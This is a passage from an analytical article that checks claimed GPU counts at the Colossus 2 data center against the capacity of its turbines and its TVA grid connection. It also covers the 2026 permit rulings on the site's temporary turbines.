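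If both figures were accurate on their dates, 42 turbines arrived between early April and the end of July. Epoch AI's estimate of IT power nearly doubled in the first ten weeks of that period. The table compares turbine capacity with the number of GPUs online, assuming the 69 turbines had the same average size as the 27.

| Turbines | Nameplate capacity | GPUs that could run at once | GPUs online, according to SpaceX or Epoch AI |
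|---|---|---|---|
| 27, installed by December 2025 | 495 MW | 171,000 to 309,000 | 110,000 in January, 220,000 in April |
| 69, by July 2026 | About 1,260 MW | 434,000 to 788,000 | 440,000 in June |

Both rows show enough power for the chips in the last column, though the April figure is enough only if each GPU needs no more than 2.25 kW, about the middle of the range. Spare turbines and summer heat would reduce the margin. Neither row shows enough power for 550,000 GPUs in January.

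For much of this time, nobody outside xAI had an official list of the temporary turbines. In July 2025, the Mississippi regulator wrote that it understood they would be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. xAI argued in court that this exempted them from permits, much as it had argued in Memphis. On 30 October 2026, federal judge Debra Brown rejected the argument and let the NAACP's lawsuit proceed. She had not ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, which could restrict the turbines while the case continues.

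The permanent plant fared better, as the state's permit board upheld the permit for its 41 turbines after a hearing on 9 and 10 November, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026). SpaceXAI has until July 2027 to remove the temporary turbines, so for several months the site's capacity depends on how quickly the permanent ones replace them.

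### The grid connection of late November

On 30 November 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 had connected to the TVA grid at 500,000 volts. IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电* reported on 2 December that TVA had confirmed the connection. Musk said the connection would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". Skidmore noted that TVA did not confirm that figure or how much power was available immediately.

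A 500,000-volt line can carry a gigawatt, so Musk's figure is plausible, but the voltage does not determine the grid allocation. At Colossus 1, about six months passed between TVA's approval of 150 MW and its full delivery. TVA's welcoming post mentioned the large batteries on the site. In *Colossus 2 набирает мощность* (2026), the Russian technology site iXBT gave their planned capacity as 3.3 gigawatt-hours. A one-gigawatt load would drain them in just over three hours.

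SpaceX will need most of that gigawatt if Musk's next claims come true. In his September post, he promised another 220,000 GB300s within a week, 220,000 in November and, with luck, 220,000 more by late December. Added to the 550,000 at Colossus 2, they would bring the total to 1.21 million GPUs, with a compute power of about 2.4 GW. Skidmore gives the data center's capacity as just over 1.2 GW, rising to 1.7 GW with two more buildings. Epoch AI's projection for February 2027 corresponds to only about 720,000 GPUs.

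Some of the new chips may be going into neighboring buildings that these capacity figures leave out. If not, 1.7 GW could power only about 855,000 GPUs at SpaceX's power per chip, even if none of it went to cooling. Skidmore also wrote that it was unclear how much of the capacity Musk claims in Memphis was operational and how much was "installed and not electrified".
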